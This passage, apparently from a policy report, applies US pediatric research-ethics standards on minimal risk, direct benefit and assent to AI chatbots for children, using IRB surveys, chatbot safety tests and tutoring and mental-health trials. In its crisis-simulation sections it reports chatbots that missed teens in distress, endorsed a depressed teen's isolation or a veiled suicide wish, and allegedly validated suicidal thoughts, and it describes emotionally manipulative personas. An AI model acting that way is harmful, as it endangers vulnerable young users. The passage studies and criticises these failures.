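A reviewer could therefore compare a chatbot's risk of causing lasting depression with the risk of paraplegia from sports or driving. The examples describe harms to healthy adults, so some harms might belong at a higher level for a child. A month of poor sleep during the school year could be worse for a 12-year-old than for the average adult.

### What reviewers think and what the data show

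Without such a method, experienced reviewers disagree widely. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues interviewed 188 IRB chairs by telephone in 2002 (a response rate of 84%). They asked the chairs to classify the risk of procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. The table gives the percentage who chose each risk level for some of the procedures. Some rows do not add up to 100 because some chairs answered "don't know."

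| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Weekly blood draw for six months | 15% | 51% | 32% |
| One drug dose with a 1-in-100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

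The single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority of chairs considered minimal risk. Most put allergy skin testing above that level, although it is routine and the definition refers to routine tests. The chairs were badly split on the confidential survey, which is the closest item to a chatbot because its main risks are psychological. They might have agreed more if they had reviewed real studies and discussed them with colleagues. Even so, AI companies probably would not classify their own products consistently using the definition alone.

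Shah and colleagues thought the majority was probably mistaken about the drug dose. They cited an estimate that a single car trip across town at rush hour carries about the same risk of death for a child as the dose does, 1 in 100,000.

Better data suggest the opposite. In *Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard*, Wendler, Belsky and colleagues (2005) gathered statistics on deaths and injuries from healthy children's everyday activities. They estimated the average risk of death per car trip at about 0.06 in a million for children aged 14 and under, and about 0.4 in a million for those aged 15 to 19. By these figures, the drug dose is about as dangerous as 170 car trips for a younger child or 25 for an older one, so the chairs who refused to treat it as minimal risk look fairly sensible.

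Wendler helped write both papers, yet their estimates differ by a factor of up to 170, even though the danger is among the most familiar and best documented of childhood. Part of the gap may exist because one estimate is for rush hour and the other is for average traffic. Estimates for a new chatbot will probably be much less certain.

The 2005 data also show that the standard is ambiguous. For every million times people play basketball, there are about 1,900 injuries, including 180 broken bones and 58 injuries that cause permanent disability. If the riskiest ordinary activity sets the limit, a study with a 1-in-17,000 chance of permanently disabling a child could count as minimal risk, though few parents would describe it that way. It seems more reasonable to compare a study's risks with those people accept for children even when the child gets nothing out of the activity, which would favor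 the car trip over a game the child enjoys.

### Slightly more than minimal risk

Section 46.406 allows research that poses a minor increase over minimal risk without directly benefiting the child, but the regulations do not define "minor." The Institute of Medicine committee endorsed interpretations such as "just a bit more" than minimal, and it wanted the limit to be the same for all children, however much discomfort their illness already causes them.

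The procedure must also resemble what the children already experience or can expect, so they and their parents have some idea of what they are agreeing to. For instance, many children with leukemia are familiar with lumbar punctures.

The study must concern the children's own disorder or condition, and what counts as a "condition" is disputed. Levine and colleagues describe a trial of oral insulin for children who did not have type 1 diabetes but whose family history and blood tests indicated a high risk of it. Fourteen review boards approved the trial. Another delayed it for six months, partly because the board doubted that children who were not ill had a condition. The board also worried about the sugar in a screening test, although the dose for a 35-kilogram child contained slightly less glucose than a medium McDonald's orange drink.

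At the other extreme, reviewers have sometimes treated adolescence itself as a condition. The Institute of Medicine committee thought that limiting the term to existing illness was too narrow. But it also thought that counting almost any social characteristic would make the category meaningless and could single out poor children for extra risk. It defined a condition as a characteristic that established evidence has shown to harm children's health or well-being or to raise their risk of later health problems.

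By that test, severe and lasting loneliness might qualify as a "condition", but ordinary loneliness should not. In the Common Sense Media survey, more than half of the children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, so counting ordinary loneliness would exempt much of a companion chatbot's market from the minimal risk limit.

Section 46.406 would be a poor basis for releasing a product, even to a severely lonely child. It permits extra risk in exchange for vital knowledge about loneliness, and an ordinary release produces no such knowledge unless somebody designs a study around it. It also seems perverse to let a companion chatbot be riskier for lonely children when they may be the most likely to become dependent on it. A company that thinks its product would relieve their loneliness should have to defend the release on that ground instead.

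### How chatbots respond to simulated crises

The most direct safety evidence comes from researchers who pose as teenagers in trouble. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 popular chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. An investigator presented each with three scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

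General assistants recognized that the teenager needed further care in 90% of conversations, compared with 40% for companion chatbots. Assistants referred the teenager to specific resources in 73% of conversations, and companions did so in 11%. The pediatricians gave the top rating for clinical appropriateness to 83% of the assistants' conversations and 22% of the companions'. The scale had three points, so a reply that missed the top rating was not necessarily dangerous.

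In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) ran a smaller, more adversarial test. Clark played three troubled teenagers and asked each of 10 chatbots to endorse six bad ideas, pressing it for a clear answer and praising it for being supportive. Clark reports that the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, but the results for the individual chatbots add up to 20.

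The chatbots seem to have handled obvious danger signs much better than harmful plans that sounded gentle. All 10 opposed trying cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed 15-year-old's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Three endorsed her wish to join those friends "in eternity," apparently without recognizing it as a euphemism for suicide.

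Both tests are from 2025, and companies have changed their products since then. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for minors, for example, came out a year later. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a companion chatbot is minimal risk, but they cannot reveal how often children come to harm. That depends on three quantities:

1. how many children have a crisis conversation with the chatbot in a year
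2. how often the chatbot responds badly in such a conversation
3. how often a bad response causes serious harm that would not have happened otherwise

Simulations measure only how often a chatbot fails to recognize that a user in crisis needs care. Suppose that 1 in 100 users has one crisis conversation a year, and that 1 in 100 of these failures leads to serious harm. A companion chatbot that misses 60% of crises would seriously harm 60 users in a million each year, and an assistant that misses 10% would harm 10 in a million. If the two guesses were each 1 in 1,000 instead, the figures would be 0.6 and 0.1 in a million, so the same simulation results are compatible with a hundredfold difference in risk.

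The ratio between the products is more reliable than either number, though it could also be wrong. Companion chatbots may attract more children in distress, which would widen the gap. Simulations also can't show how many children felt better after a conversation or went to an adult because a chatbot suggested it.

Individual cases show how severe the harm might be. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) mentions a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information related to self-harm. The lawsuit doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused his death, and a single case can't show how often such harm occurs.

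Saha and colleagues also reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI, published between 2019 and 2026. For most of the risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built few and evaluated fewer. The evaluations often measured a safeguard's technical performance instead of whether it protected children from harm. The review covered conferences on computing and security, so it would have missed clinical trials in medical journals.

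Estimating the third quantity would require longitudinal research that follows real children over time, ideally after randomly assigning some of them to use a product. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of children who used chatbots and named longitudinal research as one of the three most pressing needs.

### From one conversation to a year of use

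A reviewer with a good estimate of the risk per conversation would still have to decide what to compare it with. If each conversation has the same independent chance *p* of a harm, the chance of at least one harm in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is very small, this is close to *n* times *p*.

Suppose a single chatbot conversation were as likely to lead to a child's death as an average car trip is for someone aged 14 or under, which is 0.06 in a million. The chatbot would look like minimal risk if judged by a single conversation. Over a year, however, the risk would be about 22 in a million for a child who had one conversation a day and about 219 in a million for a child who had ten a day.

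A child who takes two car trips a day faces a risk of about 44 in a million over the same year. So a year of using the chatbot would be safer than a year of car travel for the first child and about five times as dangerous for the second, although the risk per conversation is the same. A company could make almost any product look safe by measuring risk over a small enough unit, such as a single message.

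A year of typical use is a fairer unit, because the decision is whether to give children continuing access. Reviewers should also look at heavy users, since a company can predict that some children will use the product for hours a day. The chatbot would not replace the car trips, so its risk would add to theirs.

The formula also assumes that every child faces the same risk, which is unlikely. A chatbot could have an average risk of serious harm of 1 in a million per conversation, with all of that risk falling on one especially vulnerable child in every thousand. Each of those children would face a risk of 1 in 1,000 per conversation. After a year of one conversation a day, about 31% of them would have come to serious harm. The average across all users would be about 306 in a million, which greatly understates the risk to the vulnerable children.

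The standard safeguard in medical research is to screen out children who face unusual risk. The Institute of Medicine committee expects researchers to do this for injections, for example, because they are safe for most children but dangerous for those with hemophilia. A chatbot company usually doesn't have its users' medical histories and may learn that a user is suicidal only in the middle of a conversation. If it can't identify vulnerable children beforehand, it should judge the product by the risk to those children.

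Showing that a rare harm is rare enough takes a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, if researchers follow *n* children for a year and see no cases, they can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 3/*n*. To show that a chatbot causes fewer than 22 deaths per million users a year, they would have to follow about 137,000 children for a year and find no deaths caused by the chatbot. They would also have to decide whether the chatbot had caused each death that did occur.

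### Slow harm

If a companion chatbot gradually makes a child less willing to tolerate the difficulties of human friendships, there may never be a moment when anyone notices an injury, whereas a car crash has a date and a cause. Some of the early signs are undramatic. In studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, students who worked with AI "peers" reported weaker social cohesion, and quieter students asked their teachers even fewer questions.

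Common problems are also hard to study, because many children would have had them without the chatbot. Suppose 10% of teens become depressed in a given year and a chatbot raises that to 10.5%. By the usual statistical standards, a randomized trial would need roughly 58,000 teens in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 1,000 in each group would probably miss it.

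Yet the chatbot would be causing depression in 1 of every 200 users, or 5,000 in a million. Depression is usually less severe than death, but this rate is far higher than any of the car-trip figures. A small trial that finds no significant effect on mental health is therefore weak evidence of minimal risk. It can still usefully rule out large harms, and the researchers should report the largest harm consistent with their results.

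### Different ages

In 2005, the federal advisory committee recommended comparing children with others of the same age and developmental stage. This makes sense for chatbots because children's understanding of them changes as they grow. Jayathilake and Ma describe a framework based on Jean Piaget's stages of development. In the earliest stage it covers, which Piaget placed at ages 2 to 6, users tend to treat an AI system as a social peer. In the next, at roughly 6 to 12, they understand what it is useful for but not how it works. They can reason abstractly about the technology only in the last stage.

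Risk does not necessarily fall with age. A 5-year-old may believe that a talking toy loves her, but she probably uses it with a parent nearby. A 15-year-old knows that the toy doesn't love her, but she is more likely to be alone with a companion chatbot at midnight after a breakup. A single risk rating for all minors could be wrong for both.

The risk of death per car trip is almost seven times as high at ages 15 to 19 as at 14 and under, so a strict comparison by age would permit an older teen's chatbot to be almost seven times as deadly as a younger child's. Older teens face more danger on the road partly because they and their friends are driving. The independence that driving brings is a reason to accept that danger, but that reason doesn't apply to chatbots. Age should affect how reviewers estimate a product's risk, but it is much less clear that the limit should rise because driving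 is more dangerous for teenagers.

### A baseline that moves

Two-thirds of the children in the Common Sense Media survey had used a chatbot, so chatbots are now statistically part of ordinary daily life. If reviewers include them in the baseline, a new chatbot will count as minimal risk whenever it is no riskier than the ones children already use, even if nobody has shown that those are safe.

The baseline could also drift upward, with companies in effect setting the safety standard through their own sales. If each generation of products were 10% riskier than the last, no single increase would look large, but after ten generations the risk would be about 2.6 times the original.

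The Institute of Medicine committee rejected similar reasoning when it argued that researchers could not call hitting a child "minimal risk" just because state law and majority opinion in some places allowed schools to spank children. An activity can be common and legal without being a suitable comparison. Binik's account supports the same conclusion, because a practice belongs in the baseline only if it is a reasonable part of a flourishing child's life.

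The simplest remedy is to leave the type of product under review out of the baseline. Reviewers could compare a homework chatbot with a web search or a session with a human tutor, and a companion chatbot with phone calls to friends or an online game. These activities also have risks, some of them poorly measured, but the comparison isn't circular. Chatbots might eventually belong in the baseline, as cars with seat belts do, but that should depend on good evidence about how they affect children, not on how many children use them.

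## When can a benefit to the child justify a higher risk?

A product that poses more than minimal risk must benefit the child enough to make up for it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research involving greater than minimal risk* (section 46.405) sets two main conditions. The expected benefit must justify the risk, and the balance of benefit and risk must be at least as favorable to the children as that of the available alternatives.

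A product can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose a chatbot calms many anxious teens but occasionally gives one of them dangerous advice. It might do more good than harm, yet a simpler program that offered the same breathing exercises with only prewritten responses might do as much good with less danger. The company would have to show that its chatbot is at least as good a choice as the simpler program.

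The section also covers monitoring that is likely to contribute to the child's well-being. A system that scans a teen's chats for signs of suicidal thoughts might qualify, although she would lose some privacy. The benefit probably doesn't have to be medical, since the Code of Federal Regulations applies the same conditions to research that the Department of Education conducts or funds.

### What counts as a direct benefit

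Birko and Zawati's *More than one and less than many* (2026) recounts three kinds of benefit that the bioethicist Nancy King distinguished in *Defining and Describing Benefit Appropriately in Clinical Trials* (2000). Direct benefit comes from receiving the intervention under study. Collateral benefit comes from being in the study, even without receiving the intervention. Aspirational benefit goes to society.

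Learning fractions from an AI tutor is a direct benefit to a child. A free tablet that comes with the tutor is a collateral benefit, and a better tutor for next year's students is a societal one. Only the direct benefit can justify exposing the child to more than minimal risk.

*Placebo in Surgical Research* gives two of King's reasons for not counting collateral benefits when weighing a study's risks against its benefits. If participants get better care than other patients, there may be less pressure to improve ordinary care. Researchers and sponsors also control these benefits, so they could use them to manipulate vulnerable patients into joining. An AI company could do the same by offering a free phone plan with a risky companion chatbot.

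SACHRP, the committee that advises the Secretary of HHS on research protections, took a similar view in 2023. It recommended that boards ignore "inclusion benefits" such as closer monitoring of a child's illness, and it wanted researchers to justify any indirect measure of benefit. For an AI math tutor, minutes of use would be an indirect measure, so the company would need evidence that children who spend more time on it learn more math.

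Birko and Zawati discuss parents who enroll a very sick child in a trial partly to keep up hope, and argue that this kind of benefit to parents should not count when the child bears the risk. An AI toy that keeps a 4-year-old busy for an hour helps a tired parent, but that hour is not a direct benefit to the child.

Ethicists disagree about whether a benefit counts if the study was not designed to produce it. The earliest trials of a new cancer drug, called phase 1 trials, mainly measure safety, although some patients may improve. According to Birko and Zawati, the pediatric ethicist Lainie Ross denies that such trials offer a prospect of direct benefit, because she holds that the researchers' intent is what matters morally. The American Society of Clinical Oncology has called phase 1 trials a real option for some patients who have run out of treatments.

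Ross's view would count against many companion chatbots. If a company designs one to increase the time users spend in the app, and some lonely teens feel better, their relief is a side effect. Ross's view seems too strict for a product, since the relief is worth as much to the teen whatever the designers intended. But intent is still useful evidence, because a company that aimed only for more time in the app has given reviewers no particular reason to expect less loneliness. Reviewers should therefore ask the company to show that it measured loneliness.

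A claim of benefit should also be specific. A primer from NIEHS, the federal environmental health institute, breaks direct benefit down into its nature, its magnitude (including how long it lasts) and its likelihood. "Supports emotional well-being" is too vague on all three. A reviewer could check a claim that specifies them, such as "lowers scores on a standard loneliness questionnaire by a tenth for three months in about a third of users."

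### Evidence before children take part

Under FDA's 2022 draft guidance, children can join a trial before a treatment is proven to work, but the board needs enough evidence of a possible beneficial effect. The dose and duration must also give each child a realistic chance of that benefit. Most single-dose studies of how a child's body handles a drug offer no prospect of direct benefit, because one dose is too little to help.

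The evidence can come from adults with the same condition, from animals or, for devices, from modeling and simulation. If results in adults carry over to children, FDA wants researchers to test effectiveness in adults first, so that fewer children have to take part. A device should also suit the child's age and stage of development.

Trials in adults would be a sensible start for a chatbot that treats insomnia. They would be less useful for a math tutor for 12-year-olds, because few adults are learning fractions for the first time. The developer could instead check the tutor's explanations for errors, try it on simulated students, and then run a small supervised trial with children. The trial would have to last long enough for the children to learn something. One 20-minute session, like a single dose of many drugs, would probably not be enough to benefit them.

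FDA has apparently never finalized this guidance. In April 2026, FDA's website still listed it as a draft that was "not for implementation."

A prospect of benefit is also a standard for admitting children to a monitored study, and it would be too low for a general release. FDA expects much stronger evidence of effectiveness before a company can sell a new drug. An AI company that applied only this standard could offer its product to every 12-year-old on evidence that would justify testing it on a few hundred. Requiring a prospect of benefit before a trial with children, and good results from the trial before a release, would follow the medical model more closely.

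### Component analysis and the net risks test

Most studies mix treatments with procedures that serve only the research. The main methods for reviewing these studies are component analysis, from Charles Weijer and Paul Miller, and the net risks test, from David Wendler and Franklin Miller. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the steps of both.

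In component analysis, the board separates therapeutic procedures, which researchers reasonably believe may help the participant, from non-therapeutic ones, and every procedure in the study must pass the test for its type. A therapeutic procedure must satisfy "clinical equipoise," meaning that expert practitioners honestly disagree about which treatment is best. It must also be consistent with competent care, and its risk must be reasonable given the possible benefit. The risk of a non-therapeutic procedure must be as low as a sound design allows and reasonable given what researchers might learn. If the participants are children, that risk can be no more than a minor increase over minimal risk.

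Under the net risks test, the board skips this sorting step. It reduces the risk of every intervention where it can, then compares each one with the alternatives, including doing nothing. Wendler says an intervention poses a net risk if its balance of risk and benefit is worse than that of an available alternative. Suppose the board could measure benefit *B* and harm *R* on a single scale, and the best alternative had benefit *B*′ and harm *R*′. The net risk would be (*B*′ − *R*′) − (*B* − *R*), or zero if that were negative. The board can accept a net risk if it is low enough and the value of the research justifies it. Finally, the board adds up the net risks to check that the total is not excessive.

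Wendler gives the example of a malaria trial in which every child gets the standard treatment and half also get an experimental drug. The researchers draw some blood for the children's care and some for the study. The standard treatment and the clinical blood draws need no special review, because the children would have had them anyway. The board compares the experimental drug with the alternatives. The research blood draws help none of these children, so all the risk from those draws is net risk. The board can't call that risk minimal just because children with malaria are used to needles. Frequent blood draws may make extra ones more dangerous by raising the chance of anemia.

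Wendler and Franklin Miller object that component analysis depends on an unclear distinction between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures. For example, a scan might both guide a child's treatment and answer the researchers' question. The distinction can be even harder to apply in trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. According to *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research*, it is unclear how component analysis applies to these trials.

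Equipoise can also rule out fairly harmless studies. If doctors agree that a painkiller works, there is no equipoise between it and a placebo, even if taking the placebo would only mean an hour of mild headache. The net risks test could allow a trial comparing the two. FDA's draft guidance uses the term component analysis, but it is closer to the net risks test on this point because it lets researchers withhold an effective treatment if doing so poses no more than a minor increase over minimal risk.

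Weijer and Paul Miller replied in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) that the net risks test fails all five criteria for a replacement. They argue that it does not protect participants, allow clinical research to proceed, explain how doctors may offer a trial to their own patients, deal with studies that mix interventions, or define standards that review boards can apply consistently.

This dispute is partly about whether research is a form of medical care. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* describes Miller and Brody's 2003 framework, in which participants should understand that they are volunteering for an experiment and not receiving personalized care. Weijer requires equipoise for the therapeutic parts of a trial, which keeps the trial closer to what a good doctor could recommend.

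The net risks test seems easier to apply to AI products, because a company that sells a chatbot does not usually have a doctor's duty to its users, and expert practitioners have no agreed treatment for boredom. But the complaint about consistent standards is serious, because reviewers must largely decide for themselves what counts as "low enough" risk. For children, the minimal risk limit partly addresses this problem.

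Companies would also need clear instructions on component analysis. SACHRP warned that many sponsors and researchers are unfamiliar with it, as are some boards that seldom review pediatric trials, and the regulations do not define the term.

### A tutoring app, part by part

A hypothetical math app for 12-year-olds gives hints on homework problems and remembers everything a child tells it. It speaks as a friend called Juno and sends evening notifications such as "Juno misses you!" Its maker uses the children's chats to train later models.

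Bernabe and colleagues suggest that boards score and weight the benefits and risks of a study. The scores are useful mainly because they show where reviewers disagree. The table applies a simple version of this idea to the app, with invented scores for a typical child. A risk score of 1 means minimal risk.

| Part of the app | Benefit to the child | Risk to the child | Balance | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
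| Hints | 10 | 1 | +9 | Passes as minimal risk |
| Memory of her math mistakes | 2 | 1 | +1 | Passes as minimal risk |
| Memory of personal details | 0 | 2 | −2 | Fails: no direct benefit |
| Friend persona | 1 | 4 | −3 | Fails: too little benefit |
| Evening notifications | 0 | 3 | −3 | Fails: no direct benefit |
| Training on her chats | 0 | 1 | −1 | Passes only while the risk stays minimal |
| Whole app | 13 | 12 | +1 | Seems to pass |

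The main risks of the hints are that they explain something incorrectly or that a child lets the app do her homework. Both resemble ordinary risks of schoolwork, so the hints could count as minimal risk even without proof that they help. If the app often taught wrong methods, the risk would be higher and the company would need evidence of benefit.

The memory combines two features, one that records a child's math mistakes and one that records details of her personal life. A record that she confuses area with perimeter lets the tutor choose better problems. Storing the fact that her parents are getting divorced doesn't help her with math, and it means a data leak could reveal it. It may also make Juno feel more like a confidante.

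The persona is harder to classify because it could motivate some children. A name and a cartoon face probably add very little risk. A character that says it has feelings and needs the child could encourage her to depend on it, and a small boost in motivation would not justify that risk.

Whether a notification benefits a child depends on its content and timing. A 4 p.m. reminder about tomorrow's quiz might help a forgetful child, but a 10 p.m. message saying "Juno misses you!" mainly serves the company.

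Training on the child's chats benefits later users and the company. She might use the improved version one day, but she would get that benefit even if the company had trained only on other children's chats. Including her data adds almost nothing to her benefit, so the risk has to stay minimal. This probably means removing names and leaving out conversations about personal problems. Section 46.406 would not allow a minor increase in risk, since struggling with fractions is not a disorder or condition in the relevant sense.

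The personal memory, the persona, the notifications and the training together add 10 points of risk and only 1 point of benefit. Judging the app as a whole hides this, because the hints are useful enough to bring the total to 13 points of benefit against 12 of risk, and the company could then say that the app does more good than harm. Removing the other four features would raise the balance from +1 to +10.

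The net risks test gives a similar result. Compared with the same app without each feature, the personal memory has a net risk of 2, the persona 3, the notifications 3 and the training 1. Adding these scores, for a total of 9, is a useful extra step because a company could otherwise split one risky feature into many small ones and call the risk of each minimal.

In principle, a reviewer assessing the whole app could still catch the problem under the second condition in 46.405, because the app without the extra features would be a better alternative. The company could create that version by switching four features off, so the reviewer should treat it as available even if nobody sells it.

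A better objection is that the parts of an app affect one another. If liking Juno makes children practice more, some of the benefit listed under "hints" comes from the persona. A feature's benefit is how much better children do with it than without it, so the company could measure Juno's by randomly giving some children the app without the persona and comparing their test scores with those of children who have the full app. Six features have 64 possible combinations, far too many to test, but the company could start with the few features that pose more than minimal risk.

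### Evidence on tutoring

Two randomized trials reported in 2026 had quite different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. This is more than a typical year's progress, and would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained the most.

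*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee, whose students are about the age of Juno's users. Students who had the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. They seldom used the tutor.

The Tennessee result shows why reviewers should assess the parts of a product separately. Khan Academy with an AI tutor helped a little, but the tutor itself seems to have added little or nothing. A company that reported only the combined result would be claiming that benefit for the tutor too.

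The low use could also be an argument for features like Juno. A tutor can't teach children who ignore it, and a company might say that a friendly character and regular reminders get children to use it enough to benefit. This is a reasonable hypothesis that the company should test. Relying on teachers, as in Sierra Leone, is another possible solution, since a teacher can get a class to use a tutor without anyone pretending that it has feelings.

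Together, the trials support a prospect of direct benefit from AI tutors, especially when a teacher is in charge. They give much less support for tutors that children use alone at home.

### Evidence on mental health

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomized trials with 29,637 participants. Most of the chatbots delivered a form of cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Chatbot users ended up with less mental distress than the control groups, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.46), so the average user would be less distressed than about 64% of the control group. The effect was 0.43 for depression and 0.37 for anxiety. The chatbots had no clear effect on positive feelings.

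This is encouraging, but most of these chatbots were very unlike ChatGPT. Eighteen of the trials used rule-based systems, which follow a fixed script, and ten used retrieval-based systems, which choose replies from a prepared collection. Only three tested generative systems, which compose new replies.

Generative chatbots had the largest effect on overall distress. For depression, retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest and most reliable effect, while the estimate for generative chatbots was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Generative chatbots may prove more effective as therapy, but a company can't use evidence from scripted programs to support a generative one. A script can also be checked for safety line by line before any teen sees it.

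There is also very little evidence about 12-year-olds, because Feng and colleagues were interested in ages 15 to 39 and much of the evidence concerns adults. They rated 25 of the 31 trials as at high risk of bias, and the overall quality of the evidence as low or very low. In more than half of the trials, over 20% of the people in the chatbot group dropped out.

In trials, chatbots did better than waiting lists and information such as e-books, but did not differ significantly from active alternatives such as the participants' usual treatment. Under 46.405, this evidence might be enough to start a trial of a scripted chatbot for depressed older teens, but it would not justify replacing care they already receive.

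### Evidence on companionship

There is much less good evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

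The finding does not show that AI friends make young people lonely. As in the Common Sense Media survey, lonelier people may turn to AI more, or something else, such as moving to a new school, could lead to both loneliness and AI use.

The correlation between chatbot use and loneliness could appear even if chatbots reduce loneliness. Suppose teens who start using a companion chatbot have an average loneliness score of 7 out of 10, while other teens average 4. If the chatbot lowers its users' scores by one point, they will still average 6 in a survey, compared with 4 for other teens. If it raises their scores by one point, they will average 8. Users score higher than other teens in both cases, so a single survey cannot show whether the gap has shrunk or grown.

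Feng and colleagues mention a trial in which people who used a chatbot more had a larger drop in loneliness. This finding has a similar weakness, because the participants chose how much to use the chatbot. People who were already recovering may have had more energy to keep using it.

A better study would recruit teens who want a companion chatbot, randomly give half of them access now and the rest in six months, and measure their loneliness and the time they spend with friends. Time with friends matters because a chatbot could make a teen feel less lonely while she sees less of other people. Until such studies exist, companionship is at most a plausible benefit. It could justify a small, closely supervised trial, but not much risk in a general release.

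### Does entertainment count?

A companion chatbot that doesn't reduce a child's loneliness may still be fun. SACHRP thought that direct benefit should mean clinical benefit, which would exclude fun. But its advice concerned medical products, and it would be odd to say that a child who loves a trampoline gets no benefit from it.

Research ethicists have argued about other non-medical benefits. In *Does benefit justify research with children?*, Binik (2017) examines the claim that a child who gives blood for a study learns a lesson in altruism. She also considers Wendler's argument that contributing to a valuable project, such as the rotavirus vaccine trials, makes a child's life slightly better even if the child is too young to understand it.

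Binik rejects both arguments. Children may not learn the lesson, and infants can't. To question the benefit of contributing to a valuable project, she describes a trial that cooled children with severe brain injuries and found no neurological benefit and a possible increase in deaths. The result was useful to doctors, but a parent would have no obvious reason to prefer that their child's life include the trial.

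She also has a more general objection. If boards recognize a non-medical benefit but keep the usual limit on risk, the limit alone determines which studies they can approve. If they let the benefit justify more risk, they have to compare it with the alternatives, which can become absurd. A board might have to decide whether an educational lumbar puncture is as good for a child with cystic fibrosis as medical treatment.

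Entertainment avoids the absurdity because the natural alternatives to a fun chatbot are other fun things. A child who wants a story can read a comic, play a game or use a chatbot that doesn't claim to love her. If the riskier chatbot is slightly more fun than these, only that extra enjoyment can justify the extra risk.

Skiing is easier to defend in this way, since much of the fun comes from the speed that makes it dangerous. A company could argue that companion chatbots are similar, because pretending that the character is real is the whole point. This argument has some merit, since children get a lot out of imaginary friends and novels. But if a chatbot playing a pirate begs a child to stay when she tries to leave, the begging adds risk and probably very little fun, because she can enjoy the pretend conversation without it.

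Time spent is also a poor measure of enjoyment. The daily users who told Common Sense Media that a month without AI would be hard may enjoy it, find it useful or depend on it. Researchers would learn more by asking children a week later whether they were glad they had spent the time that way.

### Teens without a tutor or therapist

The value of a chatbot also depends on what a teen would otherwise have. Wendler argues that a board should compare a treatment with the alternatives available to the children in the study. A new drug could have a favorable balance of risks and benefits in a country where children get no treatment for a disease, but an unfavorable one where they would otherwise get a better treatment.

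Some ethicists worry that this allows researchers to exploit poor children. One solution would be to compare every treatment with the best available anywhere in the world. Wendler replies that this requirement, though meant to protect poor children, could deny them an effective treatment. He would address exploitation with separate safeguards.

By the same reasoning, a mental health chatbot should be compared with the alternatives a teen has. If she can't get weekly sessions with a good therapist, those might be a school counselor with a long waiting list, a crisis line, a friend or a scripted program. Suppose the chatbot has a balance of +3 for a typical depressed teen, therapy has +8 and doing nothing has 0. The chatbot then poses no net risk to a teen with no other help, but a net risk of 5 to one who gives up therapy to use it. If a teen uses it alongside therapy, the two together should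 be compared with therapy alone.

A lack of alternatives makes a helpful product more valuable to a teen, but the product's risks are as large as they would be for anyone else, so this does not bring back the relative reading of minimal risk. A lack of alternatives also doesn't make an ineffective product valuable. For example, a companion chatbot with no evidence of benefit does not become a treatment for depression because the nearest therapist is 100 miles away.

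A company usually doesn't know which of its users have a therapist. Wendler advises boards to assess groups of children separately when their risks and benefits differ a lot, and to consider excluding those who face much higher risks. A company could approximate this by first offering a mental health chatbot through clinics and schools with long waiting lists, where staff know what other help each teen is getting. In an app store, the chatbot would be available on the same terms to teens with no other help and to teens who might quit therapy for it.

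The product can also change the alternatives. If a school district buys an AI tutor and then lays off its human tutors, human tutoring will no longer be among the alternatives at the next review, and the AI tutor will look better even if it has not improved. Reviewers should therefore compare it with the help students had before the district bought it.

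## Can a child's assent and a parent's permission work for an AI product?

A study that passes the risk and benefit tests still needs the agreement of the child and the parents. Section 46.408 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for permission by parents or guardians and for assent by children* (2020), sets the rules for obtaining it.

### What section 46.408 requires

The board first decides whether the children in a study are capable of assent, considering their ages, maturity and psychological state. It can decide this for the whole group or for each child. If the board requires assent and a child says no, HHS advises that the child's refusal prevails, even if the parents have said yes. A child who wants to join usually still needs a parent's permission.

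The board can drop the assent requirement if the children are too young or too ill to consult, if the study offers an important benefit to their health or well-being that they can't get outside research, or if the study meets the conditions for skipping consent from adults, as some reviews of old medical records do.

The exception for important benefits could allow doctors to give an experimental leukemia drug to a 9-year-old who refuses it, but the exception is fairly narrow. According to its *Waiver of Assent*, Emory's IRB generally requires assent for phase 1 cancer trials because the chance of benefit is often much lower than in later trials and children generally have alternatives.

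Few AI products would justify overriding a child's refusal. A child who refuses to use an AI tutor can learn fractions from a teacher or a worksheet, so a school could require the child to learn fractions but not to use the tutor. A parent who wanted a reluctant 12-year-old to use a companion chatbot would have an even weaker case.

If adults are going to make the decision, they shouldn't pretend that it is the child's. SACHRP's *Appendix A* calls it unacceptable to ask children for a decision and then disregard it. Researchers may still ask how a child feels about a study without promising to follow her wishes.

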